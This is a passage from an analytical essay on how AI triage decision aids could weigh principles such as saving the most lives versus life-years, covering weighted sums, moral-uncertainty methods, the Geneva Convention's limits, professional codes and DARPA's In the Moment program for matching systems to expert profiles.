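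But precise estimates almost never tie, so the second principle would hardly ever affect a decision. Suppose A's chance of surviving with surgery were 0.79. Treating B and C would still gain more expected lives, 0.80 against 0.79, so a ranking that puts lives first would choose them and give up 27 life-years for a hundredth of an expected life.

Treating small differences as ties, an obvious repair, can produce circular rankings. Suppose surgery gains 0.60, 0.56 and 0.52 lives for three patients, and 10, 20 and 30 life-years. The program treats any difference of up to 0.05 lives as a tie and breaks ties by life-years. The second patient then ranks above the first, and the third above the second, but the first ranks above the third because a difference of 0.08 lives is too large to be a tie. Which patient the program picks depends on which pair it compares first. Sorting patients into fixed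 bands avoids the circularity but brings back New York's problem with scores of 7 and 8.

In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can follow a strict order of principles when the prompt states it. To grade the answers with a single number, they gave each principle a weight large enough to outweigh everything below it. If scores move in steps of 0.1, for example, three principles get weights of 220, 20 and 1. A strict order can therefore be represented as a weighted sum with extreme weights, provided that scores come in steps.

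Researchers gave ten language models 90 dilemmas. Depending on the model, 14% to 27% of its choices violated the ranking of principles both before and after it was instructed to follow that ranking. Medical dilemmas had the highest rate, at 31%. The models were small or medium-sized, so the largest ones may do better. Some of the dilemmas also required killing a healthy person for transplants, which a triage officer would refuse too. Ordinary code applies a ranked list without exceptions, so a developer who wants a strict order can have a language model interpret the scene and use code to apply the ranking.

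### Weighted sums

A program that uses a weighted sum scores each option on each principle, multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. This lets a large gain on one principle make up for a small loss on another. Lives and life-years are measured in different units, so the program first has to put them on a common scale.

One way is to give the best option on each measure a score of 1. B and C then score 1 on lives and 16/33, or 0.48, on life-years. A scores 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, on lives and 1 on life-years. If lives get weight *w* and life-years get 1 − *w*, the totals are:

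- A: 0.75*w* + (1 − *w*)
- B and C: *w* + 0.48(1 − *w*)

These are equal when *w* is about 0.67. Below that value the program recommends A, and above it B and C. Other ways of scaling are just as easy to defend, and each changes the value of *w* at which the recommendation switches.

| How the program scales the measures | Weight on lives at which the choice flips |
|---|---|
| Best option scores 1 | 0.67 |
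| One life scores 1, and so do 55 life-years | 0.61 |
| Worst option scores 0 and best option scores 1 | 0.50 |
| Best option scores 1, counting all expected survivors and their years instead of the gains from surgery | 0.74 |

Suppose a committee settles on a weight of 0.65 after a month of debate. With that weight, the program recommends A under one scale and B and C under another, so whoever chose the scale made the decision. That makes choosing a scale a value choice, even if a programmer does it quickly.

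All four rows contain the same underlying comparison. Treating B and C gains 0.2 more lives, and treating A gains 17 more life-years, so treating B and C is better only if one life is worth more than 85 life-years. An aid that stored the exchange rate between lives and life-years would give the same answer on every scale. It would also show people what they are agreeing to. None of the three casualties has 85 years left, so anyone who sends the team to B and C must think saving a life has value beyond the years saved.

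Published scoring systems also contain exchange rates, though usually not explicitly. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* describes the system Massachusetts wrote for COVID-19. A patient gets one to four points for organ failure, based on the SOFA score, plus two points if death is likely within five years or four if it is likely within one. Patients with lower totals get priority. A reader has to do the arithmetic to find that a patient with a SOFA score of 5 who will probably die within five years gets three points, the same as a patient with a SOFA score of 11 who is not likely to die in that time.

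The best-documented weighted sum in medicine is the one used to allocate donor lungs in the United States. *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, from HRSA, the US agency that oversees transplants, lists the original weights: 25% for expected survival on the waiting list, 25% for survival after transplant, 15% for biological factors that make a match hard to find, 25% for children and past organ donors, and 10% for the ease of getting the lung to the patient.

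Before the transplant network set these weights, Valapour, Lehr and colleagues simulated six versions of the score for its lung committee (*Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, 2022). In the simulations, the old rules led to 435 deaths on the waiting list over two years, and the new versions led to between 231 and 280. Giving waiting-list survival twice the weight of survival after transplant prevented the most deaths, while equal weights sent more lungs to the patients likely to live longest with them. The committee could therefore compare the weightings by their expected results, which is more informative than comparing percentages.

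However, simulations can be wrong. This one predicted that patients with blood type O would receive transplants at a higher rate. But according to Neeraj Sinha, in a public comment to HRSA, their rate fell after the system began in March 2023, and the network rescaled the blood-type points that September. A 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, finds early evidence that overall, transplants increased and deaths on the waiting list decreased.

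In November 2025 the network's board took emergency action to raise the weight on ease of delivery from 10% to 15%, after a rise in lungs going to people out of turn. Every other weight shrank in proportion, so a child's priority fell from 20 points to 18.9. Patients and transplant doctors objected that sicker people would die waiting. Because the weights were published, critics could say exactly what they opposed, although this didn't settle the dispute.

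Some principles can't be combined into a single score. *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2024) recounts how task forces in New York and Minnesota wanted to give essential workers some priority for ventilators. They considered extra points, but dropped the principle when they saw that these workers might receive every ventilator in a severe shortage. *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues, 2020) proposes a reserve system, which divides the supply into portions and gives each portion its own priority order, so the principles don't have to be combined.

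A pitfall of reserves is that the order in which the program fills them can change who gets treated. Suppose two ventilators are open to all and two are reserved for nurses, and the patients in order of prognosis are nurse, civilian, nurse, civilian, nurse. If the program fills the nurses' ventilators first, two nurses and two civilians get one. If it fills the open ventilators first, three nurses and one civilian get one. The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center used a weighted lottery, a special case of a reserve system, to allocate the antiviral remdesivir. Reserve systems suit vaccines, drugs and a row of operating tables, but they can't help allocate a single surgical team's two hours, which are too short to divide.

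### A penalty for departing from preferred attributes

A weighted sum usually has one set of weights for everyone. DARPA objected to this in its 2022 call for proposals, using self-driving cars as the example. Developers and policymakers decide during training how much risk a car will take, without the driver's input, and the car can't adapt if someone later wants different behavior. A fixed setting may be adequate for traffic rules, which seldom change, but a commander's intent can change within a single operation.

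The call sketches an alternative that borrows from regularization, a technique in which a program pays a penalty for straying from a preferred kind of solution. Here the program balances what the situation supports against a preference for certain decision-maker attributes. The call gives no formula and invites other approaches, but a simple version would be:

score = fit to the situation − penalty strength × distance from the preferred attributes

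Suppose fit means expected lives gained, and the commander whose attributes the program should match tends to favor the young. Treating A might then be 0.1 away from the commander's profile, and treating B and C 0.6 away. With a penalty strength of zero, the program ignores the profile and picks B and C, because treating them gains 0.8 expected lives and treating A gains 0.6. Above a strength of 0.4, it picks A.

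This design can adapt to a new commander without retraining if the program has learned how choices relate to attributes. It fails when the penalty is too strong. At a strength of 2, treating B and C scores 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. Treating A gets the higher score, −0.2, even if surgery has no chance of saving A. The team would then spend two hours on a hopeless operation because it matches the commander's usual choices. A constraint that first removes useless operations prevents the worst of these errors. A designer could also cap the number of expected lives lost because of the penalty.

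The formula isn't neutral even when the penalty's strength is zero, because measuring fit by expected lives already favors one principle. The penalty only moves the program away from that principle.

### Voting and bargaining among moral theories

The designs so far assume that someone has decided how much each principle matters. Philosophers use the term "moral uncertainty" for not knowing which moral theory is right, and "credence" for a person's confidence in each theory. The same mathematics can represent a divided group if each credence is replaced by the share of people who hold that view.

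Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, compare the main methods. The most popular is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, calculated by multiplying each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory and adding the results. This is a weighted sum, and it has the same difficulty with scales, because two moral theories have no common unit.

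A common remedy is to rescale each theory's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. But adding an option nobody wants can then change the recommendation. When the surgical team's only options are to operate on A or on B and C, the program recommends B and C if its credence in saving the most lives is above 0.50. If the program also lists "operate on nobody", that becomes the worst option on both measures, and the threshold rises to 0.67. At a credence of 0.6, listing the extra option therefore switches the recommendation from B and C to A. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that one can avoid this by measuring the range only across undominated options, meaning those that no other option matches or beats on every measure.

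Another problem is fanaticism, in which a theory with little credence controls the outcome because its scores are enormous. Suppose a committee has 95% credence in saving the most lives, which favors B and C by 0.2, and 5% credence in a theory that treats abandoning A, the most urgent patient, as a grave wrong with a score of −100. The first theory contributes 0.19 in favor of B and C and the second contributes 5 in favor of A, so A wins. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) proposes discarding the most extreme scores before averaging, or taking the median. Either method can stop a fringe view from dominating, but it also ignores that view in the rare cases when the stakes really are that high.

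Voting doesn't require a common unit of value across theories because it counts only which option ranks first under each theory. With two options, the side with more credence wins, so a committee split 51 to 49 always follows the majority, even when the majority's preference is slight and the minority considers the choice catastrophic.

Bargaining methods model the theories as negotiating parties. The standard method, the Nash solution, raises each theory's gain over a fallback outcome to the power of the credence in that theory, multiplies the results, and picks the option with the largest product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that when two theories disagree about two options and the fallback is the worst result for each, the solution is a lottery that gives each theory's preferred option a probability equal to the credence in that theory. With 60% credence in saving the most lives and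 40% in saving the most life-years, the team would treat B and C with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4, so the lottery's weights are assigned to theories instead of patients.

Bargaining is more useful when a compromise option is available. Suppose the surgeons could spend one hour on an operation that only controls A's bleeding, giving A a 0.35 chance of survival, and spend the other hour on B. That would gain 0.75 lives and 27 life-years, which is close to the best option's result on lives and well above the worst option's result on life-years. At the same credences, the Nash solution is to choose this option without a lottery.

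The drawback of bargaining for triage is that the result depends on how decisions are grouped. If two theories give great weight to different choices, bargaining over both together settles each choice in favor of the theory that gives it more weight, but bargaining over them separately can mean a coin toss each time. Casualties arrive one by one, and the program can't determine in advance which later choices to include in the bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness.

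Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue in *Accounting for Context* that credences should also change with circumstances. In their example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded country can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many diabetics may need. The insulin matters most if the blockade lasts, but the robot lacks the time and computing power to predict that well. They would therefore lower the robot's credence in utilitarianism when it evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient.

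Szabo and Modgil prove that the program can therefore choose an option that every theory ranks lower. Suppose one theory scores two options 10 and 9, and another scores them 2 and 1, so both prefer the first. If uncertainty cuts the credence in the first theory to 0.1 for the first option but leaves it at 0.5 for the second, the weighted totals are 2.8 and 5, and the second option wins. They regard this as a statistical paradox and not necessarily a fault, but in triage the choice would be hard to defend to a casualty's family. The robot's problem is a poor forecast, and the program could show that as a wide range around the forecast without changing the weight given to consequences.

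### Keeping prognosis apart from values

The same separation matters in every design. If A's chance with surgery were 0.85 instead of 0.6, treating A would gain 0.85 lives, against 0.8 for treating B and C. Saving the most lives would then favor A, as saving the most life-years already does, and no weighting of the two principles could favor B and C. If A's chance were below 0.29, B and C would lead on both measures. The two principles disagree only when A's chance is between 0.29 and 0.8.

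If a program outputs only a ranking, users can't tell which kind of case they are looking at. The problem is worst in a model that learned its rankings directly from past decisions, because it may contain no separate survival estimate to display. The alternative is to build the aid in two parts, one that estimates outcomes and one that applies the weights, so that the second part can't alter the first.

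Such an aid can run two tests to report what drives its recommendation. If it counts one life or 55 life-years as 1 and gives lives a weight of 0.7, it recommends B and C.

1. Hold the weight at 0.7 and vary the estimate. The recommendation changes to A if A's chance is above about 65%. If the plausible range is 50% to 70%, the choice depends on the prognosis, and examining A again might settle it.
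2. Hold the estimate at 60% and vary the weight. The recommendation changes to A if the weight on lives is below 0.61. If reasonable people on the staff would defend 0.5, the choice also depends on values, and examining A again at the same 60% won't help.

If neither test changes the answer, the medic can act on it with more confidence. The aid should also vary the estimate and the weight together, because two small changes can change the answer even when neither would alone. B and C stay ahead if only the estimate changes to 64% or only the weight changes to 0.62, but A comes out ahead if both change.

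Separating the two parts takes care because value choices can enter a score that looks purely clinical. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* examines three ways of dividing the same SOFA scores into priority tiers, because different cutoffs may widen or narrow racial disparities in the raw scores. The cutoff is a value judgment, like SALT's gray tag. The researchers also followed the standard practice of counting a missing measurement as normal. That may do little harm in a hospital, but most measurements are missing at a disaster scene, so the same practice would make the casualties nobody has examined look the healthiest.

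### One recommendation or a short menu

The last design leaves the weighing to a person. The program lists the feasible options, removes the dominated ones and shows the rest with their effects. With the short operation included, the surgical team would see:

| Option | Expected lives gained | Life-years gained |
|---|---|---|
| Operate on B and C | 0.80 | 16 |
| Short operation on A, then operate on B | 0.75 | 27 |
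| Full operation on A | 0.60 | 33 |

A menu of options doesn't require weights for the principles, and it may show a surgeon a compromise they had overlooked. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, similarly distinguishes models that advise from models that have to act themselves. Its grading rules sometimes let an adviser finish by explaining the tradeoffs among valid options, while a model that has to act is more often expected to decide.

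The main argument against menus is that they take time to read. A team about to spend two hours in surgery has time to read three lines, which takes half a minute, but a responder on the first pass has less than a minute for each casualty, and reading a menu could use up half of it. The number of options also grows quickly. Two surgeons choosing among ten red-tagged patients start with 45 possible pairs, and each principle the program adds tends to leave more of them undominated. Someone must then choose which three to show, which is a value judgment as hidden from the user as a numerical weight.

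A single recommendation is quicker and more consistent than a list of options. If every medic chooses from a list, casualties with the same injuries may get different treatment depending on who reached them. A soldier without medical training may also not know how to use a table of life-years. But a single recommendation leaves out everything in the scaling table above, so the person who follows it can't know that a different programmer would have sent the team to someone else.

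*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of the ethics of crisis technology, cites experiments suggesting that advice and task delegation preserve people's engagement and ethical compliance better than autonomous triage does. This is a reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't settle whether software should give a single recommendation, since that is also advice. The study also says that a triage system should show its uncertainty and priority rules to both supervisors and the people it classifies.

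The aid can do much of that with one line of text. For the two original options, it could display "Operate on B and C. Choose A if A's chance is above 65%, or if 0.2 lives matter less to you than 17 life-years." Staff can set the weights and practice with them before an incident, when they have time to debate whether one life should count for more than 85 life-years. The medic would see only the recommendation on the first pass, while the surgical team, which has two hours to commit, would see the full menu.

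## Whose values the system should follow

If staff set an aid's weights before an incident, someone has to decide whose view of the tradeoffs those weights express. The candidates are lawmakers, professional bodies, military commanders, medical officers, the medic using the aid, panels of experts, patients and the public. They have authority over different parts of the decision, so a designer can follow more than one. The law excludes some reasons for putting one casualty ahead of another, but the choices it leaves open are harder to settle.

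### The legal floor

In war, Article 12 of *Geneva Convention (I)*, the 1949 treaty on wounded and sick soldiers, sets the minimum standard. Each side must care for the wounded soldiers in its power, including the enemy's, without adverse distinction by sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinion or similar criteria. It may not wilfully leave them without medical care. The article also addresses triage directly: "Only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adds in its casebook that nationality is not a reason to treat someone first.

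"Urgent medical reasons" is more workable as a standard if the likely benefit of treatment counts as a medical reason too. The surgical team can then defend, on medical grounds, starting with either A, who will die without surgery, or B and C, who each have an even chance. The article doesn't settle which choice is better. Read literally, the phrase could mean that the sickest always come first, which would require the team to treat A first. But that reading would make the US military's expectant category illegal, because the category sets aside some of the most urgent casualties.

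Article 12 restricts the reasons a medic may use to decide whom to treat first. A medic may treat a sergeant from the same platoon before an enemy prisoner if the sergeant is bleeding faster, but the same order is unlawful if their injuries are equal and the medic chooses the sergeant because of the uniform.

According to the ICRC's *Requirement to provide medical care to one's own forces*, a post on its law blog, a force breaks the law if it fails to care for civilians or for enemy fighters who are out of the fight, but how much care it owes seems to depend on what is feasible.

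The convention applies to armed conflict, not to a peacetime train crash. In peacetime, national law, including anti-discrimination law, sets the minimum requirements, which vary by country. A developer who adapts a military decision aid for a civilian ambulance service has to recheck its legal settings.

### What professional codes add

In October 2023, the World Medical Association (WMA), which represents national medical associations, rescinded its *Statement on Medical Ethics in the Event of Disasters* (1994). Writers on triage still quote the statement, which allowed only medical criteria and did not cover wars.

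At the same assembly, members adopted the WMA's *Statement on Medical Ethics during Public Health Emergencies* (2023), the closest it has to a current statement on disasters. The statement ordinarily gives priority to the patients with the greatest need, provided that treatment can help them. In extreme conditions, physicians may set some patients aside if others are more likely to benefit or if more people can be saved. The ordinary rule favors A, and the rule for extreme conditions favors B and C. Whoever declares the conditions extreme therefore decides the case, so an aid that follows the statement needs a setting for extreme conditions and a record of who changed it.

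The new statement is also less strict about other criteria. It requires triage to rest "principally" on factors that the medical community determines and that bear directly on a person's health. That wording leaves room for secondary, non-medical factors, but the statement doesn't list any. It is also unclear whether the statement covers mass-casualty incidents such as bombings. It borrows a definition of emergency centered on epidemics, bioterrorism and toxins, though it adds that emergencies can result from a wide range of hazards.

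The WMA has a stricter text for war, the *Statement in Times of Armed Conflict and Other Situations of Violence* (1956), which members also revised in October 2023. Physicians may distinguish between patients only on clinical facts. They must refuse illegal or unethical orders, and armed forces may not compel them to break the profession's rules. Age is a clinical fact when it predicts who will survive surgery, but much less clearly so when a team prefers A because A has 55 years left to live. The code therefore leaves little room for the goal of saving the most life-years.

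### One's own side and troops who can return to duty

Many soldiers would expect their own medics to come to them first, and there are serious arguments for this. A state that sends people into danger owes them care in return. The ICRC post discusses the legal scholar Marco Sassòli's claim that a force without any medical service violates its legal duties to its own troops. Soldiers may also fight better if they trust that help will reach them. Most people also think that ties between comrades, like those between relatives, justify some partiality.

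These arguments support having a medical service and staffing it well, but they don't show that a lightly wounded comrade should be treated before a dying prisoner. Taurek would let the owner of a drug save one person instead of five, but a medic's supplies belong to the state and come with legal conditions. A wounded prisoner is no longer a threat. Each side also benefits from a rule of impartial care, because its own soldiers may be captured too.

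Reverse triage, which gives priority to troops who can return to duty, is easier to defend in a local emergency than as a way to shorten a war. Suppose an enemy is about to overrun an aid post. A medic can bandage four soldiers who could then defend it, or spend the same time saving one who is bleeding to death. If the post falls, all five may die, so even someone who cares only about how many survive might choose the four.

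That is still hard to describe as an urgent medical reason. But often the medical queue doesn't need to change, because a commander can have other soldiers bandage the four and send them back to the line, leaving the medic with the fifth. If only the medic can do the work, the conflict with Article 12 is real, and an aid shouldn't settle it with a weight that someone chose for ordinary days.

### Commander, medical officer and medic

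DARPA takes its definition of triage from the US military's course on emergency war surgery, in which staff sort casualties according to the tactical situation, the mission and the available resources. This seems to conflict with Article 12, but the two are compatible if the mission determines what resources the medics have and medical reasons determine who gets them first.

Under that division, the commander decides where the aid post stands, when the unit moves, and how much risk a helicopter crew should take. The medical officer sets the order of treatment with whatever time and supplies are left. The table applies the same division to the other candidates.

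| Source | What it can settle | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Which reasons may never set priority | The choice between two lawful reasons |
| Professional bodies | What counts as a clinical reason, and which orders to refuse | How many aircraft or beds there are |
| Commander | Mission, transport, acceptable risk to rescuers | Who comes first among patients awaiting care |
| Medical officer | Triage policy, including cutoffs | Whether the mission goes ahead |
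| Treating medic | Findings, estimates, and exceptions when the facts differ from the plan | Whose life is worth more |
| Expert panel | Which tradeoffs are medically defensible | Which of them a society should prefer |
| Patient | Whether to accept treatment | Whether to go ahead of someone else |
| Public | General principles, through law and consultation | Individual cases |

The boundary between the commander's decisions and the medical officer's is easiest to cross through logistics. Butterfield, Wooldridge and colleagues (2026) write in *Explosive Weapons Trauma Care Collective (EXTRACCT) Clinical Practice Guideline* that military hospitals in war zones may transfer civilians to keep beds free for injured combatants. Civilians may also receive a first operation to control the damage and then be ineligible for further care. A transferred civilian goes to a hospital that may be less capable,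 while the military hospital holds the bed for a soldier who isn't yet wounded, even though nobody at the bedside ranked a soldier above a civilian. An aid that applies such eligibility rules will reproduce any preference they contain, even if it ranks the eligible patients impartially.

Sometimes the commander is also a physician, as in DARPA's example of a hospital commander, a colonel who is a trauma surgeon. If the colonel regularly sends prisoners out early, the reason may be a shortage of beds, which is a commander's concern, or a lower regard for prisoners, which no physician may act on. A program that learns only from the colonel's choices can't distinguish between these reasons. The WMA asks physicians in war to think carefully about dual loyalties, and a profile learned this way could hide them.

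The medic at the scene has the best view of the casualty, so the medic should be able to correct the aid's facts, but that doesn't mean the medic's values should decide. Karadag and Hakan report that health professionals' triage decisions vary greatly in tabletop exercises. *Fair prioritization of casualties in disaster triage* (Ghanbari, Ardalan and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of a pandemic triage tool in which nearly 30% of triage officers lacked confidence in their decisions and about 55% of cases needed arbitration. Someone who is unsure of their own decisions may want guidance more than an aid that copies their habits.

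Patients can still refuse treatment in any emergency. If A is conscious and declines surgery, the dilemma disappears, so the aid needs a way to record a refusal. Patients can't claim a particular place in line, but Karadag and Hakan cite a WMA declaration that entitles patients to a fair selection procedure when treatment is scarce.

### What the public and triage experts prefer

Surveys can show which principles people would accept, although a majority can't authorize what the law forbids. For *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, Keßler and Krumpal (2025) recruited 1,998 people in North America and Europe through an online panel in August 2023. Each participant imagined sitting on an ethics committee with one ventilator for two patients, both of whom would almost certainly die without it. The researchers randomly varied eight features of the patients to estimate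 how much each feature alone changed a patient's chance of being chosen.

| Feature of the patient | Change in chance of getting the ventilator, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 80% chance of survival, compared with 20% | +29.9 |
| 50% chance of survival, compared with 20% | +18.6 |
| Age 75, compared with 25 | −28.3 |
| Age 50, compared with 25 | −11.5 |
| Has children | +9.4 |
| Vaccinated | +7.7 |
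| Does volunteer work | +3.8 |
| Overweight | −3 |
| Disabled | −1 (not statistically significant) |
| Already on the ventilator | No effect |

Respondents gave the most weight to survival and youth, and almost none to disability. They also favored parents and volunteers, a preference that most experts reject and that is not based on clinical facts. A developer who copied the public's average weights in full would therefore build in preferences that a physician in war is not permitted to follow.

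A developer also can't take an aid's weights directly from the table, because the effects depend on the range the researchers chose. The effect of survival would probably have been smaller if the options had run from 40% to 60%. Respondents always chose between two individual patients, so the results don't show whether the public would pass over A to treat both B and C. The respondents were 35.6 years old on average, and Keßler and Krumpal suggest that older people might favor older patients.

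Respondents also rated the fairness of eight procedures on a scale from 1 to 6. Giving priority to the best prognosis scored 5.0, youngest first 4.4 and sickest first 4.2, although the first and last of these rules often favor different patients. A lottery scored lowest, at 2.4. Yet when the researchers offered a lottery as a third option in five of the ten choices, respondents took it 20.3% of the time, and 61.6% of respondents chose it at least once. Many people seem to accept a lottery for some pairs of patients even though they dislike it as a general rule.

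The averages also hide disagreement about how much survival should count. The effect of an 80% rather than a 20% chance of survival was 31.6 points larger among people who rated priority by prognosis as fair than among those who rated it unfair. An aid set to the average would follow a compromise between these groups.

In 2017, Ghanbari and colleagues interviewed 30 people in seven Iranian cities: 21 clinicians with experience of disaster triage, five medical ethicists and four clerics. All 30 wanted urgent cases to have priority, and some also thought it fair to favor patients whom treatment would help. More than half thought age was a reasonable way to choose between patients with similar needs. Nearly half would also consider whether the right treatment was available, since giving priority to a patient with a head injury doesn't help if the city has no neurosurgeon.

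Most of them accepted some non-medical criteria too. An anesthetist would choose a parent of five or six children over a single man, and an ethicist would give priority to responders injured during the rescue. A cleric supported drawing lots among ten casualties with equal priority. Some of the criteria conflict. Several people wanted to put disabled and elderly casualties first because they are vulnerable, while others favored those who could live independently afterward or who had more years left. With 30 interviews, the study is better evidence of the range of views than of how common each one is.

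The two studies agree on survival and youth, and participants in both gave some weight to being a parent. The studies can't show how clinicians differ from the public, because they covered different countries and used different methods and cases. Keßler and Krumpal compared their respondents' choices with published expert guidance and found a good match on prognosis and age. The main differences concerned prosocial behavior and taking a ventilator away from someone already using it. Taking the ventilator away troubles experts but made no difference to respondents. Keßler and Krumpal propose running the same experiment with medical staff, which would allow a direct comparison with the public.

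### A pool of experts or one commander

DARPA's program takes its targets from people already trusted with triage decisions, rather than choosing a single correct set of values. Its 2022 call for proposals describes two models.

In one model, the software serves troops with little medical training and follows a group of highly experienced triage decision-makers. For evaluations, DARPA expected a pool of perhaps three to five people, who answer the scenarios independently and aren't asked to reach a consensus. The software has to match the largest cluster of attributes in the pool. This model suits users who have no expertise worth copying, and it treats casualties the same way across the force.

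Following the largest cluster can lead to a different decision than taking an average. Suppose five surgeons say how many expected lives they would give up to treat the person who will certainly die without help. Three answer 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, and two answer zero. Treating A saves 0.2 fewer expected lives than treating B and C, so the first three would treat A and the other two would not. The average answer is 0.18, which sends the team to B and C, even though none of the surgeons gave that answer and most of them would treat A.

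Following the cluster avoids this problem but makes the outcome depend on who is in the pool. If 60% of all qualified surgeons would treat A, the majority of a random pool of five would still favor B and C 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for a pool of 101. A handful of experts may be enough to test whether the technology works, but a standard for an entire force needs a larger pool and a public account of how its members were chosen. Experts also have no special authority on whether urgency should outweigh numbers, though their training helps them see the harm each choice would do.

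In the other model, the software follows the colonel who runs a combat support hospital. DARPA reasons that the colonel would probably be held responsible for every decision in the hospital, including those of an autonomous system, and so would need the system to match him or her closely before letting it work unsupervised. A question-and-answer session before deployment would establish the match. DARPA also assumes that the colonel belongs to the trusted group or resembles its members, so matching the system to one person assumes that someone has vetted that person.

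Both models stem from DARPA's objection that values fixed by developers at design time can't follow a commander's changing intent. Its self-driving car example also raises a problem of trust, because a driver can't inspect how the car weighs risks and has to rely on the manufacturer. Insurance can partly compensate when the car acts differently than the driver would have, but DARPA sees no equivalent for difficult military decisions.

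This is a good argument for making some settings visible and adjustable, but a weaker one for copying one person. A committee could approve several settings in advance and let a commander switch between them, which would also allow the aid to adapt. Some values should be fixed at design time. For example, the ban on ranking patients by nationality doesn't change even if a commander's intent changes by the hour.

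The argument from responsibility has a similar limit. Officials often answer for applying rules they didn't write, though it does seem unfair to blame the colonel for choices that follow from values the colonel rejects. For officials to be held responsible fairly, they need to know the rules, have a chance to object, and be able to refuse to use the system. None of these conditions requires the software to share their personal tradeoffs.

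### Testing personal profiles against the floor

The program's teams have measured how strongly people favor casualties from their own unit and how strongly they favor casualties who aren't to blame for the event. Both tendencies are common and understandable, but an aid that followed them in war could conflict with Article 12. Belonging to the same platoon isn't a medical reason to treat someone first, even when the other casualty is an ally or a fellow citizen from a different unit. Innocence isn't a medical reason either, so a bomber wounded by the bomb has the same claim to treatment as a bystander with the same injuries.

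Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) developed measurements for the program, starting with willingness to deny care, concern for quality of life and priority for mission success. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, they accept that a system modeled on one person may depart from medical standards and amplify that person's biases. For example, a profile with a strong preference for quality of life could lead the system to give severely disabled patients lower priority. They argue that personal profiles should complement doctrine and never override it, so that standards keep care consistent.

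That is the right order of authority, but it has to be built into the software by making the standard a hard constraint. If the standard is just one term in a weighted sum, a strong enough profile will outweigh it.

Even a hard constraint is difficult to write here, because the law forbids favoring someone for a particular reason, while a program's constraints usually remove options regardless of the reason. Banning "treat our own soldier first" would be absurd when that soldier is the more urgent case. Testers can better check for bias by swapping the casualties' affiliations, keeping every medical fact the same, and running the program again. If the order changes, affiliation influenced it. They can test for the influence of blame in the same way. They also have to look for indirect clues to affiliation or blame, such as a uniform in a photograph or a description of who drove the car. Some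 facts associated with affiliation are medically relevant. For example, if a soldier's blood type is on file and the aid post has matching blood, that soldier's better prognosis can count.

Once a program meets this test, fewer decisions depend on a medic's profile. The table groups the main tendencies by how well they comply with Article 12 and the WMA's code for war.

| Tendency | May a profile use it to set the order of treatment? |
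|---|---|
| Favoring one's own unit | No |
| Favoring the blameless | No |
| Favoring the mission or return to duty | No, though a commander can pursue the mission through transport and supplies |
| Favoring a better quality of life | Doubtful, since disability resembles the criteria that Article 12 lists |
| Favoring more years of life | Doubtful, unless age is evidence of the chance of survival |
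| Weighing the most urgent patient against the most survivors | Yes |
| Setting how low a chance of survival makes a casualty expectant | Yes |
| Staying with one patient or moving on to look for others | Yes |

The remaining discretion is narrow, but its consequences are large, because the weight given to urgency over numbers is enough to determine whether the team operates on A. The excluded tendencies may still be worth measuring, though the aid shouldn't reproduce them. A medic who learns in training that they strongly favor their own unit can watch for it, and an instructor can discuss it with them.

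### When care depends on who is on duty

Suppose two surgeons at the same hospital alternate shifts, and each has a lawful personal profile. The first surgeon's profile gives priority to the most urgent patient, and the second's to saving the most people. Patient A has a 60% chance of living if he arrives during the first surgeon's shift and no chance if he arrives during the second's, even though the injuries, supplies and hospital are the same.

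Defenders of personalization can reply that this already happens, since surgeons without software disagree too, and that the aid at least makes the difference visible. If A is equally likely to arrive on either shift, A's chance beforehand is 30%, the same as under a coin toss between A and the other two. Someone who thinks the coin toss is fair might therefore see little wrong with letting the roster decide.

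But a coin toss is a procedure that a hospital can announce and defend, and nobody designed the roster to give patients equal chances. A's family could ask why that shift mattered, and the hospital could answer only that its surgeons have different dispositions. The WMA holds that people affected by such tradeoffs have a right to know the criteria. A hospital can publish one policy much more easily than a new one for every shift. Software can also make the variation worse, because a program can apply a mild preference for urgency to every casualty in every ward it serves, while a tired surgeon with the same preference may act on it only in some cases.

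Karadag and Hakan describe a proposal for pandemic triage committees, so that a team decides instead of a single physician. They also cite a Toronto working group that wanted governments to involve the public in choosing triage criteria and to publish the reasons. A decision aid could take its range of permitted settings from such a process, within the law, and let the medical officer choose from that range.

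The wider the range the policy allows, the more the aid's recommendations depend on which surgeon is on duty. If surgeons can set their profiles to give up at most 0.1 expected lives to treat the most urgent patient, every surgeon's aid will recommend B and C, because treating A instead would give up 0.2. Personal profiles would affect only closer cases. If the policy allows 0.3, A's survival depends on who is on duty. A hospital that permits the wider range should be able to explain what patients gain from it, since a surgeon's greater comfort with the software helps A only if it leads to better care.

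## Measuring how a person makes triage tradeoffs

To give each surgeon a personal profile, a hospital first has to learn how that surgeon makes tradeoffs. Few people can readily say how many expected lives they would give up to treat the most urgent patient, and the number they state may not match what they do. In the Moment researchers instead infer the tradeoff from people's choices. They pick an attribute, write probes (short scenarios with a question) to reveal it, and turn a person's answers into a profile. They then compare the profile with a system's choices to get an alignment score.

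### Choosing the attributes

In its 2022 call, DARPA told teams to start from an existing theory of decision-making and to choose attributes before writing scenarios. One example of an attribute was whether a person holds out for the best option (maximizing) or takes the first that is good enough (satisficing). DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) defines a key attribute as something that shapes an expert's difficult decisions "outside of their competence and expertise". Its examples are values, how much information experts need, and how they handle uncertainty. Because the definition covers more than values, a medic's habit of waiting too long for information could count as an attribute, and a system that matched it would copy a weakness.

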